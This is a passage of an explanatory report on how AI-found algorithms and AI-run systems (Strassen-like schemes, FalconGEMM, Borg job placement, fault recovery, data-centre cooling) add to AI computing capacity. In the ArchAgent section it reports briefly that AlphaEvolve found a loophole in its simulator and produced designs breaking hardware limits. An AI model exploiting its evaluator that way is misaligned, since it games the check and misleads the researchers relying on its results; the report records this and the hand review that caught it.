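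The known methods with exponents near 9/4 don't speed up multiplication at practical matrix sizes. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of OpenAI's October results, notes that the original proof yields "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass calls his own algorithm "galactic", the field's term for methods that are faster only at sizes nobody will ever use. He builds a block scheme like Strassen's but far larger. By a rough count from his formulas, getting below even the old exponent bound of 2.371 this way requires a scheme for matrices with more than 10¹⁶ rows and columns. The weight matrices in a large language model usually have thousands or tens of thousands.

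Unlike the upper bound, OpenAI's November theorem applies at every size. Maier reports that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2, not counting additions. The table gives the numbers for n = 8,192, the size at which Fawzi and colleagues timed AlphaTensor's schemes.

| Method for two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | Multiplications |
|---|---|
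| Textbook | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Strassen's scheme, 13 rounds | 9.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| A 48-multiplication scheme, six rounds, then Strassen's once | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| OpenAI's lower bound | 3.2 × 10⁸ |

In theory, a method could use 1,700 times fewer multiplications than the textbook one, and about 270 times fewer than the best combination in the table. No explicit algorithm comes close to that at this size, and such a method may not exist. The lower bound is probably far too low for small matrices. For n = 2 it gives three multiplications, but mathematicians proved decades ago that the minimum is seven.

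At this size, the theorem also only about doubles the known lower bound. According to Maier, Markus Bläser had already proved a bound of about 2.5n², which is 1.7 × 10⁸ for n = 8,192. Below n = 625, the older bound is stronger. The theorem settles what happens as matrices grow without limit, but a discovery system could still find a much better scheme at the sizes that matter for AI. So far, the systems have found gains of a few percent at those sizes.

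## Why fewer multiplications rarely shorten training

One round of Strassen's scheme needs fewer operations than the textbook method, additions included, once the matrices have 16 rows and columns. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (Pogue and Nicolici, 2025) lists eight earlier attempts to run it on ordinary processors and GPUs. The smallest matrices it sped up had between 896 and 20,000 rows, depending on the attempt. The threshold is higher in practice because an operation count leaves out other work that takes time, the largest part of which is moving data.

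### What an addition costs

Modern accelerators do most of their arithmetic in units that can perform only one operation, which Nvidia's GPUs call tensor cores. *Convex Hull 3D Filtering with GPU Ray Tracing and Tensor Cores* (2026) gives this operation as D = A × B + C, where each matrix is a small block of fixed size, 16 × 16 for 16-bit numbers. The circuits compute the product by the textbook method, and a program can't make them do fewer multiplications. The textbook method's only additions are running totals of products, and the "+ C" lets the tensor core do these in the same operation. Strassen's scheme also has to add blocks such as a₁ and a₄ before it multiplies, and the chip must do that in its slower general-purpose units.

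A programmer can still apply the scheme to large blocks and let the tensor cores multiply those blocks in the usual way. This saves one block multiplication in eight, but the block additions it requires involve a lot of memory traffic for little arithmetic. To add each pair of numbers, the chip reads two numbers and writes one, which moves six bytes in 16-bit arithmetic. These chips need to do a hundred or more operations per byte to stay busy.

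Take two n × n matrices of 16-bit numbers and a chip that performs F operations and moves B bytes a second. The textbook method needs about 2n³ operations. One round of Strassen's scheme removes an eighth of them, n³/4, and so saves n³/(4F) seconds. Each of its 18 additions works on blocks of n²/4 numbers, reads two and writes one, and uses two bytes per number, which comes to 1.5n² bytes. Together the additions move 27n² bytes and take 27n²/B seconds. The scheme saves time only if

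n³/(4F) > 27n²/B, or n > 108 × F/B.

Nvidia rates its H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations and 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so its break-even matrix size is about 32,000. The H20 has slightly faster memory (4 trillion bytes a second) but performs only 148 trillion operations a second, so its break-even size is about 4,000. Above the break-even size n₀, the scheme saves 12.5% × (1 − n₀/n) of the running time for a matrix of size n, so a matrix twice the break-even size gains only about 6%. These figures assume the chip multiplies at its rated speed. At 70% of that speed, the H100's break-even size drops to about 22,000.

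Better software lowers the threshold further by fusing steps (merging them into one kernel, as TVM does). *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does much of this. It reads each part of an input matrix once and forms all the sums it needs from that part before writing them out. It then adds each block product into the answer without first sending it to main memory. For one round of Strassen's scheme on square 16-bit matrices, the paper's formula gives n > 52 × F/B, roughly half the earlier threshold.

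The table applies both formulas to several chips, using the manufacturers' ratings. A 32-bit number takes four bytes, which doubles the traffic.

| Chip and number format | Trillion operations per second | Trillion bytes per second | Break-even n, no fusing | Break-even n, with fusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 32-bit | 15.7 | 0.9 | 3,800 | 1,800 |
| V100, 16-bit | 125 | 0.9 | 15,000 | 7,200 |
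| A100, 32-bit | 19.5 | 1.6 | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 1.6 | 21,000 | 10,000 |
| H20, 16-bit | 148 | 4.0 | 4,000 | 1,900 |
| TPU v5p, 16-bit | 460 | 2.8 | 18,000 | 8,500 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 3.35 | 32,000 | 15,000 |

Many of the weight matrices in a large language model are big enough to benefit from fewer multiplications on an H20, but most are too small to benefit on an H100. The H20 is unusual because Nvidia designed it for China and cut its arithmetic speed, but not its memory, to meet US export rules.

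The same accounting explains why the newer schemes save so little time. When AlphaEvolve lowered the rank for 4 × 4 matrices from 49 to 48, it saved one block product. With n = 8,192 on an H100 and no fusing, one block product takes about as long as two block additions, so about two extra additions would cancel the saving. The schemes also differ widely in how many additions they need. Strassen's scheme used twice has 432 nonzero entries in its lists u, v and w, each standing for a block that the program must read and add. The rank-49 schemes that Fawzi and colleagues found with AlphaTensor have between 455 and 636.

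Repeating a scheme also takes memory. Dayton and Baker (2026), in *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication*, note that if a program keeps all the block products, N rounds of Strassen's scheme leave it with (7/4)ᴺ × n² numbers to store, or 5.4n² after three rounds. Their variant reapplies the scheme to only four of the seven products and computes the other three in the textbook way. On a single thread, it never stores more than 2.25n² numbers, however many rounds it runs. If T is the share of the textbook work that remains after many rounds, then T = (4T + 3)/8, so T can't go below 75%. The variant therefore has the textbook exponent of 3, which is worse than Strassen's, but it beat their full Strassen program by a margin that grew with matrix size. With three rounds on one thread of an ordinary processor, it took 80% of the standard library's time.

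### Small and oblong matrices

Few of the products in a neural network are square. For an M × K matrix times a K × N matrix, five of Strassen's additions work on the first matrix, five on the second and eight on the result. The same reasoning as before gives the condition

7.5/M + 7.5/N + 12/K < B/(4F).

Each term on the left must be smaller than the right side, so one small matrix dimension is enough to rule the scheme out. On an H100 without fusing, K must exceed about 14,000, and M and N must each exceed about 8,900, no matter how large the other two dimensions are. On an H20, the minimums are about 1,800 for K and 1,100 for M and N.

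The products inside attention fail this test on every chip in the table. Attention splits its work among many heads, and each head's matrices typically have a side of only about 128. Large models also spread their weight matrices over many chips, which leaves each chip with a thinner slice. When a trained model writes its answer one token at a time, M is the number of conversations it is handling, and the chip spends its time fetching weights. Zhu and colleagues found that their system should use the textbook method whenever memory access already limits speed, since a low-rank scheme would only add memory traffic.

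Training is more favorable in this respect because a chip processes thousands of tokens at once, which makes M large. The model's width and how finely the developers have divided it then set the limits.

### Rounding error

Neural networks use numbers with few digits, so the additions that Strassen's method performs before multiplying can introduce rounding errors. A common 8-bit format keeps four significant binary digits, so between 32 and 64 it can represent only multiples of 4. Suppose that a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0, b₂ = 1 and b₄ = 64. The textbook method computes c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄ and gets the correct value, 1. Strassen's method computes c₂ as m₃ + m₅, where m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄) and m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄. The chip has to round b₂ − b₄ from −63 to −64 before multiplying, so m₃ is −64. Since m₅ is 64, the sum is 0 instead of 1, because the rounding removed the contribution of b₂.

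In the textbook method, the error in an entry depends on the size of the terms that make up that entry, but in Strassen's method, large numbers elsewhere in the matrices can make a small entry inaccurate. According to *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (2026), all Strassen-like methods meet only a weaker error bound than the textbook method, though rescaling the matrices first can help a lot when their entries vary greatly in size. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) cites a proof by Miller that the stricter bound requires on the order of n³ operations, so no asymptotically faster method can guarantee it. In that paper's experiment, a simple Strassen program failed the test for the top accuracy grade.

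A careful choice of scheme reduces the numerical error. One of the factors in the error bound is 144 for Strassen's scheme used twice. Fawzi and colleagues, who did not optimize for accuracy, report that it ranges from 136 to 1,046 for AlphaTensor's schemes of the same rank. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8* (2026) rewrites known schemes in different coordinates without changing the number of multiplications. In 8-bit arithmetic, this reduced the measured error of every scheme tested by a factor of at least 1.14.

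The consequences for a language model can still be severe. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, in which two rounds of Strassen's scheme in 8-bit arithmetic replaced the matrix products in every linear layer except the last. The test covered 512 versions of the scheme that differ only in where the plus and minus signs go. Strassen's original version raised perplexity, which increases as a model gets worse at predicting text, to 63 times that of the normal 16-bit model. Across all versions, perplexity ranged from 1.37 times the normal value, which is already clear harm, to 1,056 times. Tests on random matrices with independent entries would not have revealed these differences, because all the versions have the same error on such matrices.

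*Beyond Accuracy* also deals with a subtler fault, in which the model's output for an early token depends slightly on later text. The rows of the first matrix belong to successive tokens, and sums such as a₁ + a₄ mix early rows with late ones. In exact arithmetic, the late rows cancel out of the early results, but rounding makes the cancellation incomplete. In training, this would give the model a little information about the words it is supposed to predict. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem as long as the sums fit the format, because nothing is rounded.

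### Fewer bits instead of fewer multiplications

Developers who can tolerate some rounding error have a simpler option, which is to switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The H100 multiplies 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, and each number needs half the memory traffic. One round of Strassen's scheme makes a matrix product at most 8/7 times as fast (a 14% gain). Even if the additions took no time, five rounds would give a factor of 1.95, still slightly less than the switch to 8-bit numbers gives. The switch also causes errors, but it rounds each number separately, whereas Strassen's scheme mixes unrelated entries.

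The two methods can be combined, but Strassen's sums lose the most accuracy in 8-bit arithmetic. High-precision work isn't an obvious use for the schemes either. *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* says that low-precision hardware is much faster than high-precision hardware, that the gap is growing, and that much recent effort has gone into getting high-precision results from low-precision hardware. One such method, the Ozaki scheme, cuts each number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces on the low-precision units and adds up the results. In the experiment where the Strassen program failed, the Ozaki scheme earned the top grade at every matrix size.

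### AlphaTensor's timings

These obstacles help explain the best-known measured gains, which Fawzi and colleagues got by using AlphaTensor to tune schemes for two chips. On 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, the scheme for Nvidia's V100 was about 8.5% faster than the standard routine, and the one for Google's TPU v2 was 10.3% faster. Applying Strassen's scheme twice gained about 4.2% on the V100 and 6.6% on the TPU. All of these schemes use 49 multiplications instead of 64, which would make the product 31% faster if additions took no time. AlphaTensor's lead over Strassen therefore came from additions that suited the compiler rather than from fewer multiplications.

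The gains were larger for larger matrices. On the TPU, a scheme tuned for matrices of size 16,384 was 15.8% faster than the standard routine at size 20,480. The researchers did not count the time spent splitting the matrices into blocks and assembling the result, because custom code can avoid that work almost completely. They also had to fix the V100's clock speed for the final measurements, because when it varied, the same scheme's lead over Strassen's ranged from 4% to 11.6% in repeated tests.

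The TPU test used 16-bit numbers, as was normal on that chip, but the V100 test used 32-bit numbers. The V100's tensor cores accept only 16-bit inputs, so the test did not use them. By Nvidia's ratings, 16-bit products run eight times as fast on that chip, so a network that tolerates 16-bit numbers could gain far more from switching to them than from the 8.5% speedup. As the table shows, matrices of size 8,192 are well above the schemes' break-even size on the V100 in 32-bit arithmetic, but below it in 16-bit arithmetic unless the software fuses steps.

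Later chips can do even more arithmetic in the time it takes to move one byte. The V100 could perform about 17 operations in that time in the 32-bit test, while an H100 can perform about 295 in 16-bit arithmetic. AlphaTensor had also tuned its schemes to the older chips. When Zhu and colleagues ran AlphaTensor's own software on an A100 and an H20, the software exceeded the chip's rated speed on a few very large matrices but was often slower than the standard library on small ones. Judging by their averages, it was about as fast as the library on the A100 and roughly a tenth slower on the H20. With long texts, the larger schemes needed more fast on-chip memory than the A100 had available, so the software used plain Strassen instead.

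### FalconGEMM

Zhu and colleagues then got clear gains from the same collection of schemes, which is the best evidence that such schemes can be useful in practice. Their system, FalconGEMM, was developed by researchers at Tencent with partners including Nvidia. It takes its coefficients from AlphaTensor's published code, for grids of two to five blocks on a side. It generates a fused kernel for each scheme and chip, estimates from the matrix shape which scheme would be fastest, and uses the textbook method if none would help.

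The test covered 960 matrix shapes from two language models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B) and a video generator (HunyuanVideo), with 512 to 20,480 tokens at a time. The table shows the average speedup over the best standard library.

| Chip and number format | All 960 shapes | Only shapes where FalconGEMM chose a low-rank scheme |
|---|---|---|
| H20, 8-bit | 7.59% | 11.20% |
| H20, 16-bit | 7.50% | 11.06% |
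| A100, 32-bit | 11.82% | 17.03% |
| AMD processor, 32-bit | 12.17% | 12.55% |
| Intel processor, 32-bit | 12.94% | 14.33% |
| ARM processor, 32-bit | 17.85% | 17.85% |

The researchers also timed whole models in the stage where they read the prompt. Compared with PyTorch and its usual libraries, this stage ran 18.12% faster on the A100 in 32-bit arithmetic, and 12.24% and 11.46% faster on the H20 in 16-bit and 8-bit. These gains are larger than those for single matrix products, probably because a finished model's weights never change. The software could therefore add up their blocks once, in advance, instead of for every prompt. The prepared weights take up more memory than the originals, 1.75 times as much with Strassen's scheme.

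The software does best with large schemes, such as the rank-49 ones for 4 × 4 blocks, when the products involve a lot of arithmetic per byte, and with smaller schemes otherwise. A separate test on the H20 used only Strassen's scheme with 16-bit numbers. A basic version was 5.32% faster than Nvidia's library on average, and a fused version was 7.83% faster. The final version was between 3.07% and 17.13% faster, depending on the size. Using seven multiplications instead of eight can account for a gain of at most 14.3%, so the best of these results must come partly from better kernel code.

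Extra memory traffic can also slow down the multiplications themselves. An intermediate version fetched data from scattered places in memory, which drew so much power that the H20 slowed its clock from 1.80 to 1.61 gigahertz. The researchers solved this by changing the order of the work.

It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to training, because Zhu and colleagues tested only finished models. During training the weights change at every step, so the software would have to recombine them every time. That should add little time when each step processes many thousands of tokens. The backward pass is harder to judge, because one of its multiplications uses two matrices that are both new at every step. The effect of rounding on training is also unknown. FalconGEMM's relative error was about 17% lower than that of AlphaTensor's software, but Zhu and colleagues didn't report whether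 the models' answers got worse. Given the results with Qwen2.5, that is a serious omission for the 8-bit figures.

The choice of chips matters even more. Every gain in the table comes from using the H20 or 32-bit arithmetic, which have low break-even sizes. Developers normally train large language models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia rates the A100 as 16 times faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. Zhu and colleagues did not test the H100, where the formulas predict little or no gain at most sizes. Ordinary kernels are also improving. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) reports kernels for Nvidia's newer B200 that beat the best setting of Nvidia's own library on 59 of 60 shapes, and by 4.94% on average. They do this mainly by arranging the work and the data better, without a new scheme or additional rounding error.

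On the right chip, though, the gain would not be negligible. In the 14-billion-parameter model that Agarwal and colleagues timed, the kernels for matrix products and attention took up 64% of the training time. If all of these kernels ran 7.5% faster, the run would be about 4.5% shorter by Amdahl's formula, compared with the 1% saved by AlphaEvolve's block-size rule, which left the arithmetic unchanged. The 4.5% figure is optimistic because low-rank schemes can't speed up most of attention. Still, premise 2 (that the gains are too small to matter) depends partly on current hardware. The same mathematics would be more valuable on a chip with slower arithmetic or faster memory, and export limits on arithmetic speed push chip designs in that direction.

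### Chips designed for Strassen's scheme

A chip designer can avoid most of the memory traffic by building the additions into the circuit. Pogue and Nicolici did this on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Their design adds the blocks on their way to the multipliers and combines the products as they come out, so no intermediate result goes to memory. It works at full efficiency on matrices as small as 24 × 24.

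With one round of the scheme, the design needed 896 of the FPGA's multiplier units, while a comparable ordinary design needed 1,024. With two rounds, it needed 882 instead of 1,152. The clock ran more slowly, but the better two-round version still did 22% more work per multiplier unit, at 361 megahertz against the ordinary design's 388. In a full system running the image classifier ResNet-152, a two-round design performed the equivalent of 1.12 textbook multiplications per multiplier in each clock cycle. The theoretical limit is 1 for an ordinary design and 1.31 for two rounds.

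This saving may disappear on a custom AI chip. The design uses whole numbers, and each round of additions makes the inputs one bit longer. Pogue and Nicolici's FPGA has multipliers that are already wide enough for the extra bits. On a chip whose multipliers are built to fit their inputs, the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of its width. Going from 8 to 9 bits makes each multiplier about 27% larger, which more than cancels the saving of one multiplier in eight. Going from 16 to 17 bits makes each one 13% larger, which nearly cancels it. So the trend towards fewer bits makes Strassen's scheme less useful in hardware too.

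### Network layers that imitate it

The largest speedups come from giving up the exact product. In *Changing Base Without Losing Pace*, Ailon, Bercovich and Weinstein (2025) replaced the matrix products in neural networks with an operation that has the same form as Strassen's scheme but learned coefficients. It cuts both matrices into 4 × 4 tiles and turns each tile into a list of r numbers. It then multiplies matching numbers, adds up the results and converts each list of totals back into a tile. Most of the work is r ordinary products of smaller matrices, which tensor cores handle well. With r = 49, the operation can reproduce the exact product by using Strassen's scheme twice. A smaller r requires less computation but generally gives only an approximate product.

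At r = 32, it needs about half the arithmetic of an ordinary product but, for 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, four times the memory traffic. On an H100 with 16-bit numbers, it was still close to 1.5 times as fast at that size and about 1.6 times as fast at 16,384. The saving in arithmetic outweighs the extra traffic even on a chip where exact schemes fail. The timing left out the steps that normally come between two layers and assumed the software had already converted the weights.

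The effect on quality varied. Ailon and colleagues trained an image classifier with 4.3 million parameters, and its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.1% with r = 32. They attribute the gain to the extra parameters, since each tile of 16 weights becomes 32 trainable numbers. In a classifier five times as large, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2% at best. It stayed low even with r = 49, which is enough to compute the product exactly, so the new layers were evidently harder to train.

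The evidence for language models is incomplete. The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, from scratch with r = 24. It was ahead of the ordinary version after 280 billion tokens, but they lacked the computing power to finish the run. The tiles also mix neighboring tokens, so the model could see a little of the text it was meant to predict. The researchers acknowledge that their workarounds limit what they can conclude from the result.

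Layers like these could raise the algorithmic multiplier, which exact schemes don't change. To judge them, the evaluator has to train a network and measure how well it performs, because counting multiplications doesn't measure this. A discovery system looking for better layers would therefore be doing machine learning research.

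## Better-run data centers as extra computing capacity

A data center also loses computing capacity before any arithmetic starts. Processors sit idle when their machine has no memory left, accelerators wait while a crashed training run restarts, and pumps and fans use part of the electricity. Reducing these losses gives a company more computing from its existing sites. AlphaEvolve has reduced the loss from memory shortages across all of Google's data centers.

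### Placing jobs on machines

Google's Borg software assigns each job to a machine. Jobs need both processors and memory, and a machine that runs out of either can't take another job, so whatever it has left of the other is stranded. Novikov and colleagues treated this as a packing problem with two quantities, processors and memory, whereas FunSearch's bin-packing rule had dealt with one. The machines are the bins, and jobs are packed into them as they arrive.

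AlphaEvolve had to improve the function that ranks the machines for each job. Borg first finds the machines with enough room, so a bad ranking can waste space but can't put a job where it doesn't fit. Let c be the job's processor needs as a share of the machine's free processors, and m its memory needs as a share of the free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg picks the machine with the highest score, though it also takes other objectives into account. The table shows the scores of three machines for a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory.

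| Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 processors, 8 GB |
| 8 processors, 10 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 | 6 processors, 2 GB |
| 16 processors, 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 | 14 processors, 56 GB |

The third machine scores best. The second scores worst because the job would leave it with six processors and hardly any memory. The terms m/c and c/m penalize this imbalance. Their sum is lowest, at 2, when the job takes equal shares of both resources. When one share is four times the other, the sum is 4.25, and the machine ranks below every balanced machine, however full the balanced one is. The terms c and m favor machines with plenty of room, which is the opposite of the common rule of choosing the fullest bin.

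The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centers that used historical snapshots of jobs and machines. AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using, and the team tested the new rule on more recent data not used in the search. Google then deployed the rule across its data centers. Measurements on the real machines agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources on average. Google chose the rule over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to place the jobs, because the rule performed better and engineers can read the short function and predict what it will do.

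### How much of the 0.7% reaches AI

The rule counts processors and memory but not accelerators, so Google did not gain 0.7% more TPUs. According to *LAVA* (2024), a paper on how Borg places virtual machines for cloud customers, Google keeps separate pools of machines for different types of customer workload. In the types that can include GPUs, each virtual machine gets a fixed slice of the hardware. A large training run is a different problem because it needs thousands of accelerators at once.

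Some of the gain helps AI training directly, because ordinary processors do part of the work. They prepare training data, feed it to the accelerators, and run the programs that a model writes while it learns to code. But this work is usually the cheaper part of training, and extra processors don't speed up a run whose accelerators are already busy.

The rest has to take an indirect route. If Google needs fewer ordinary servers for the same work, it can put the money and electricity into accelerators instead. Suppose that electricity is the limit, and that the ordinary servers draw S megawatts and the accelerators A megawatts. Needing 0.7% fewer servers frees at most 0.7% of S, so

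increase in accelerator capacity ≤ 0.7% × S/A.

The gain for AI is at most 0.7% if the servers and accelerators draw equal power, and at most 0.23% if the accelerators draw three times as much as the servers. The real gain is smaller, because a server draws more power once its stranded processors are in use. The gain also shrinks as accelerators make up more of the fleet.

Google must also decide to use the freed capacity for AI. Demand is not lacking, since Nusca (2026) reports in *Google to Meta* that Google could not supply all the AI capacity Meta wanted. But the freed capacity need not go to Google's own models. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity that its own researchers are queueing for the rest* describes competition for chips inside the company. Capacity sold to another AI developer still contributes to AI progress, though not to Gemini.

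Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's data centers are becoming more efficient but its AI infrastructure is growing even faster, and that the company's electricity use reached a record in 2025. That year, Google signed contracts for 12 gigawatts of clean energy capacity, more than in any earlier year, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026).

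### Faster software on ordinary servers

Google has also used AI to reduce the work its ordinary servers have to do. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for wasteful passages in the company's billions of lines of code. The team collected about 55,000 past changes that had made programs faster and sorted them by the mistake they corrected. A monitoring tool samples all running programs to find the functions that use the most processor time. ECO searches these functions for code that resembles a known mistake, and a language model writes a correction. The correction must pass automatic tests, a second check by the model, and review by the engineers responsible for the code.

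A typical mistake is to add items to a list one at a time without reserving space. The list keeps outgrowing its memory, so the program has to move it. One extra line that reserves enough space at the start avoids this. Reviewers accepted about 40% of the corrections for this mistake without comment, but only 5% of those for a harder type of mistake that often required restructuring the code. In one case, a reviewer replaced a correct change with a different one, processor use rose sharply, and Google had to undo the replacement.

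Within a year, ECO made more than 6,400 changes to production code, and Google had to reverse fewer than 0.5% of them. The savings were equivalent to several hundred thousand normalized cores, a unit based on the work one processor core does on a reference machine. Lin and colleagues don't give the size of the fleet in this unit, so the savings can't be compared with Borg's 0.7%. In their tests, which used an early model, Gemini Pro 1.0, human experts generally wrote better corrections. ECO was useful because it could cover far more code than people could. Lin and colleagues estimate that the language model's work for 10,000 changes would cost about $3,000.

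In their 2026 update on AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues report that the system reduced write amplification in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data the database physically writes for each byte a user asks it to store. This reduces storage traffic, but they don't say how much computing it saves.

The update also credits AlphaEvolve with insights that made software take up nearly 9% less storage. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same result in detail. A compiler can replace a call to a function with a copy of the function's code, which can make a program larger or smaller. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for this choice that shrank Google's programs by 8.79% on average, compared with the standard rule in the LLVM compiler. Google already had a neural network for the same choice that achieved 8.52%, so the new rule improved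 on it by about 0.3 percentage points, though the rule's 143 lines of code are also easier to install and maintain.

When Chen and colleagues optimized for program speed instead of size, the first search stalled at 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule. After about a week, a stronger model starting from scratch had only matched LLVM's rule. It beat the rule, by 0.61%, only when it started from the first search's best result. The researchers also had the language model write rules with adjustable settings and used an ordinary autotuner to choose the values. In the search for smaller programs, this reduced the share of invalid candidates from over 65% to 13%.

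Two of their early results concern XLA, a compiler for AI programs. One search found a method for choosing among equivalent versions of a program, and it did 7% better than hand-designed methods on estimated cost. Another search decided how to divide a neural network among many TPUs, and after a week its results were about as good as the best entries in a public contest. Both problems are much closer to training than those in the storage results, but neither experiment measured a training run.

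*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve processor caches. A full cache has to discard something to make room for new data, and a good choice avoids slow reads from memory later. In two days, AlphaEvolve found a rule that let a simulated four-core processor running recorded Google workloads perform 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle than the best earlier rule. On a more heavily studied set of single-core tests, the gain was 0.9% after 18 days. Either gain would require building a processor with the new rule. The researchers checked the final designs by hand because AlphaEvolve had sometimes produced designs that broke hardware limits and had found a loophole in the simulator.

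### Keeping accelerators at work

Better scheduling of accelerators directly increases the computing capacity available for AI. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) measures how efficiently Google uses its TPUs by multiplying three shares. The first is the share of the fleet's time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once. The second is the share of that time in which the jobs make progress, as opposed to loading data or restarting. The third is the program's ideal running time divided by its actual running time. If the shares were 90%, 90% and 50%, the fleet would do about 40% of the work it could do in theory. Better scheduling and fault recovery raise the first two shares, while AlphaEvolve's Gemini kernel raised the third.

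*Eva* (2025) describes a scheduler for rented machines, including ones with GPUs. It packs jobs together, avoids combining jobs that slow each other down, and moves jobs when a better arrangement appears. In a real test with 120 jobs, it raised the share of GPUs in use from 67% to 76% and cut costs by about 16%, compared with giving each job its own machine. In simulations with 6,274 jobs from Alibaba, it cost 13% to 42% less than other schedulers.

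For the largest training runs, failures waste more capacity than poor packing does. All the chips normally work in step, so one broken chip stops the whole run. *FFTrainer* (2025) notes that the 16,384-GPU cluster that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed about every three hours, which is less than one failure per GPU every five years. After a failure, the software must find the fault, replace the machine and reload a saved copy of the training state. If this takes 30 minutes, the cluster loses about 17% of its time. *MeCeFO* (2025) cites a report from Alibaba that handling failures took up 31.19% of its time.

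Companies have shortened these interruptions considerably. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the company's system identified more than 44,000 failures in three months, about one every three minutes across its clusters. The system diagnoses faults automatically and keeps backup copies on other machines in the cluster, so a restart doesn't have to wait for remote storage. *MoFa* (2025) gives average recovery times of 141, 262 and 307 seconds on clusters with thousands of GPUs, depending on how much of the job has to restart. Weighted by how often each type of restart occurs, the average is just under four minutes. At that rate, a cluster that fails every three hours would lose about 2% of its time to recovery.

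Larger clusters fail more often, which makes recovery more valuable. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), researchers from Meta and elsewhere divide the GPUs into groups, each with its own copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the others continue training. This method cut the interruption from each failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on training from 44% to 80%, which is consistent with a failure about every 18 minutes. The same GPUs did 1.8 times as much useful work, with no meaningful loss of accuracy in the finished model.

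This gain is much larger than any AlphaEvolve has made in Google's own training, and it came from designs by researchers. Part of it depends on how neural networks train, because the groups have to combine their results correctly when one is missing. Other parts, such as finding a faulty machine or storing backups, are ordinary computer engineering. A discovery system could work on those using a failure simulator as its evaluator, without any information about what the chips compute.

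### Cooling

The remaining loss is electricity that never reaches the computing equipment. Engineers measure it by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.5, a site uses an extra half a watt for each watt of computing. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that cooling uses 7% to 30% of a data center's energy.

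Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One set of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment. Two other sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid unsafe recommendations. In tests at a working data center, the system reduced the energy used for cooling by 40% and the total energy overhead by 15%.

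At first, human operators carried out the recommendations. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes a new version that Google let control the cooling directly in 2018. Every five minutes, the AI predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the best one that met the safety limits. The site's own control system checked each instruction, and operators could switch the AI off at any time. Energy savings averaged about 30%, limited partly by the narrower range of settings Google allowed for safety. These savings freed electricity that Google could use for AI, even though the system's knowledge and outputs were tightly restricted.

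*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites criticism that the 40% result was not peer-reviewed and that others could not reproduce it. It also cites a 2025 trial in a production data center that saved less, 14% to 21%. That trial used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions lead to good results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because Google may have used only prediction.

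Google now has little overhead left to remove. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives an average PUE of 1.09 for its large data centers, compared with an industry average of 1.56. The table shows how much more power would reach the computers if a site cut its overhead by 15%, as in the 2016 test, and kept the same total power supply.

| Site | PUE before | PUE after | Extra power for computing |
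|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 1.56 | 1.48 | 5.7% |
| Google's Mesa data center, latest quarter | 1.22 | 1.19 | 2.8% |
| Google average | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.3% |

### When saved electricity becomes computing

Saving electricity adds computing capacity only if power limits how many chips a company can run. Epoch AI's *Google Mesa* estimates that the computers at Google's data center in Mesa, Arizona, draw 183 megawatts and have the capacity of 290,000 Nvidia H100s, at a capital cost of $6.9 billion. If the site can't get more power, the 2.8% gain in the table makes room for chips equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. Google would still have to buy the chips, but it wouldn't need a larger grid connection.

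If chips are scarce instead, the same improvement only lowers the electricity bill. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, Google would save about $3.7 million a year, enough to pay for the equivalent of about 160 H100s at Mesa's average cost. The cooling improvement can therefore be worth fifty times as much computing in one situation as in the other.

Power has become a common limit on computing capacity. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, described energy and data centers as a bottleneck alongside chips, according to Fortune (2025). The market for cooling control has changed accordingly. Evans and Gao presented their energy savings mainly as a benefit to the climate, but Gao now runs Phaidra, which sells cooling control to AI data centers as a way to get more computing from the same power.

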